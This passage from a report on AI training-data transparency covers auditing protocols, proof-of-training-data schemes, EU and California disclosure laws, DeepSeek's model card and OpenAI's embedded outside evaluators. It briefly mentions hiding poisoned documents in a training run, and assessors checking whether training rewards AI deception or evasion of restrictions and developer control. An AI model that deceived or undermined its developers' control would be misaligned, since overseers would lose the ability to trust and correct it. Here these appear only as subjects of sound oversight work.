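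| Search service | Is this passage in the corpus? | Questions nobody thinks to ask |
| Auditor access | Does the developer's account fit its data? | How outsiders can check the auditor |
| Proof of training data | Did the model learn from this dataset? | Whether the dataset is lawful, safe or good |

Even a very short source list can be useful. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI names its web crawler, GPTBot, and explains how sites can block it. Site owners can therefore search their logs for visits by GPTBot. A visit to a page doesn't establish that the page passed OpenAI's filters, but the absence of visits would be some evidence that OpenAI did not collect the page directly.

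Mixture tables would help a team building a substitute corpus most, because the team would no longer have to train a long series of small models to find good proportions for its data sources. Filtering code helps only if the developer also releases the trained quality classifier and the score a page needs to pass. With all three, anyone could run the same filter on Common Crawl, including spammers, who would learn how to get past it.

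Developers who report how much a benchmark overlaps with their training data need to state how they measured it. Anand's search of OLMo 2's corpus matched 53% of the eligible MATH-500 questions when looking for shared runs of 15 words, but 35% when looking for runs of 25 words. A developer could truthfully report either figure. It could also report each model's score on the questions without a match, which would better help readers judge how far to trust the full score.

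A search service would let people choose what to look for in the training data. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues showed in 2024 that this is practical at scale. Their search index, infini-gram, covers 5 trillion tokens of public text and takes about 7 bytes per token. At that rate, an index of V4-Flash's training data would need about 224 terabytes. The main risk is that users could extract private text, such as medical records, by searching for a phrase and then trying one possible next word after another. A developer could prevent most of this by accepting only long passages, so that users can confirm only text they already have. Novelists could still check whether the data includes their books.

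Supervised auditors can ask broader questions, such as whether the developer removed the data it said it removed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses what a developer may want to hide from evaluators, including weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, since an unpublished exam they give the developer to search for may end up in the next model's training data. One solution is for auditors to run the search themselves on the developer's computers and take away only the number of matches.

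### Proving that a model was trained on a stated dataset

All of these disclosures depend on the developer using the data it describes. A company could let auditors search a clean corpus after training on another. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince someone else which data produced a set of weights. Combined with earlier proposals for checking training runs, such a procedure could work like this:

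1. Before training, the developer gives the auditor a hash of the dataset, code and settings, which commits it to them.
2. The auditor replies with a random number. The developer has to use this number to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, so it cannot pick a convenient order.
3. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and sends the auditor a hash of each copy.
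4. After training, the auditor picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training in each, and checks that it leads from one saved copy to the next.
5. The auditor checks that the last copy is the model that the developer released.

Suppose the developer divides the training run into 10,000 intervals and uses undisclosed data in 100 of them. An auditor who repeats 300 intervals chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of those 100 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This takes 3% of the original computation, or about 60,000 chip-hours for V4-Flash. But if only one interval uses undisclosed data, the chance falls to 3%. One interval of V4-Flash's training would contain 3.2 billion tokens, easily enough to hide 250 poisoned documents.

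The auditor has to allow for small rounding differences unless the developer made training reproducible bit for bit, as Gensyn did with OPEN-1B. A dishonest developer can try to hide changes within those differences.

Choi and colleagues also developed a test that takes less computation because it does not repeat any training. A model briefly memorizes the text it has just been trained on, so between two saved copies, its loss should fall more on the text from that interval than on text that comes later in the stated order. If the developer claims to have used a set of documents but left them out, the loss on those documents will not show the extra drop. The researchers tested this on small language models, including one with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters. The test works well for finding missing text but cannot reliably detect a small amount of undisclosed extra text, because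 the auditor doesn't know which text to measure the loss on.

The auditor still needs to see the data and the saved weights, and so needs a secure place to work. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need, because the developer could prove that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in 2024. For an image network with 10 million parameters, the system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images. V4-Flash is more than 28,000 times larger, so this is far from practical for a large language model.

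Proofs about individual documents take much less computation. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. To prove that a document is in a corpus of 10 billion, it supplies the 34 hashes needed to get from that document to the final hash, which total about a kilobyte. If the developer sorts the documents by hash and an auditor has checked the sorting, it can also prove that a document is absent by showing the two adjacent entries it would fall between. Both proofs work only for exact copies, because changing one comma changes the hash.

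These methods have to start before training, or at least depend on records the developer kept. They also can't establish where a text came from, so a proof that a model was trained on a certain essay doesn't show whether a person or another model wrote the essay.

### The EU's public summary and private file

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". According to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site, new models have needed a summary since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027.

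| Subject | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones; a general description of the others |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for what types of content |
| Pages from its own crawlers | Crawler names, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
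| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, if they are on the market |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The list of domains is the most useful item for publishers because it names specific sites, though smaller companies may list fewer. The other items are less helpful for reproducing or auditing a model. Providers report the amount of data as a range, and DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens and V4-Flash's 32 trillion fall into the same one. They don't have to give each source's share, so a provider could complete the form honestly and outsiders still couldn't tell whether code made up 10% or 50% of the training data.

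Providers must also keep fuller technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. It covers the computation used for training, where the data came from, how many data points there were, and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned the data and checked for unsuitable sources and bias. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the competitive argument for withholding information is weaker here. However, the documentation only describes the data, and the provider writes that description.

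Open-source models are exempt from this fuller documentation, though not from the public summary, unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If the larger V4-Pro trained on the same 32 trillion tokens as V4-Flash, the standard formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Attention and post-training could easily push the total above it. Outsiders cannot complete this calculation, though it may determine whether European officials can demand DeepSeek's full data documentation.

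The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first used its new powers to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It could test a model's behaviour by evaluating it, but would probably need the records or the data themselves to find a false statement about the model's data.

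### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. The law covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no general exemption for open-weight models. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics the summaries must cover, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, licensing, copyright, personal information, cleaning, dates of collection and synthetic data. Developers may give ranges and estimates for datasets that keep changing.

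The law sets no penalty of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through its existing law against unfair competition. It is also unclear how specific a "high-level summary" must be. A developer that named every dataset and one that wrote "public internet data" would both claim to have complied.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that it takes trade secrets without compensation, and that it is too vague. In a motion, xAI said that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which states may require more easily than other speech, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

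Details of data selection can be very valuable, as xAI says, but a company can describe its data at a high level without revealing them. California's law doesn't clearly define how much detail it requires. At the appeal hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer about the limits of its power to demand such information.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the argument on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force. The appeal concerns only the refusal to block the law, so even a ruling for California would not settle the constitutional questions. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undermine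 other transparency laws.

### What companies have filed

The first filings give little detail. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's filing groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's disclosure also names only broad categories. Because OpenAI describes its systems together, a reader can't tell from the filing whether two of its models learned from different data, or which one used more code.

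DeepSeek's card for V4, dated April 2026, shows how little a general statement about training data helps with reproduction or auditing. The card describes the architecture in some detail, including both attention methods and the optimiser, but divides the pretraining data only into two main categories. "Public Data" is freely accessible information from the internet, which DeepSeek collected and filtered by unspecified "technical methods". "Licensed Data" is proprietary datasets obtained from third parties under signed agreements. The card gives no sources, sizes, shares or dates for either category.

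Readers cannot tell from DeepSeek's description of its training data how much of the text came from the web and how much from publishers, whether DeepSeek searched the text for exam questions or how many it contains, or whether the crawler obeyed sites' opt-outs. DeepSeek states that it complies with intellectual property law, but readers have nothing to check this against.

In the card, DeepSeek discloses that it used some licensed text, which it had not mentioned in its description of V3's base model. It also says that its researchers produced the question-and-answer pairs for later training, and that a small portion of these may be based on user input with identifying details removed. An outsider can't tell from this how much user data reached the model, if any, or which product it came from. The card does not mention reinforcement-learning tasks or graders, although V4's technical report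 describes reinforcement learning as a major part of post-training.

Companies that distribute DeepSeek's V4-Pro know no more about its training data than anyone else. In its model card, NVIDIA (2026) enters "Undisclosed" for how DeepSeek collected and labelled the data. It gives the size as "More than 10 Trillion Tokens", the same wording as the top range in the EU's form. DeepSeek's technical report is much more precise about the size. Stanford CRFM reports that DeepSeek scored only 32 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index.

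DeepSeek could improve the card considerably without publishing any training text. It could add a ten-row table with the share of each kind of data, the crawler's name and the number of matches with common exams, which would answer many of the questions above. Only the data shares would help competitors much in building a better model.

### OpenAI's offer to outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, the company announced that outside groups could assess its models during training as well as before release. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI named no partner and set no access terms. The offer therefore did not commit OpenAI to showing anyone the training data.

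OpenAI wanted assessors to examine whether its training methods reward deception or getting around restrictions, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). That is hard to determine without some of the training data. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for outside reviews of the whole post-training process, including intermediate models, reward signals and fine-tuning datasets.

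The terms became clearer on 16 November, when OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Depending on the assessment, access can include "training and evaluation data". Apollo is to get "relevant training data", along with intermediate models and records of changes to training. METR can study the model's attempts in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.

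The programme covers some data, mainly from the later stages of training. "Relevant training data" could include pretraining text, but none of these provisions guarantees a search of the full pretraining corpus. Apollo may be able to judge whether a grader rewarded dishonesty, but outsiders cannot use the programme to find out whether OpenAI used a publisher's archive or whether an exam leaked into the training data.

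Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has described the conditions of its access in the most detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI decides on any request for more. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

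Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their agreement helps prevent selective redaction. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions limit what readers can check. Apollo also plans to publish a separate report on whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' control.
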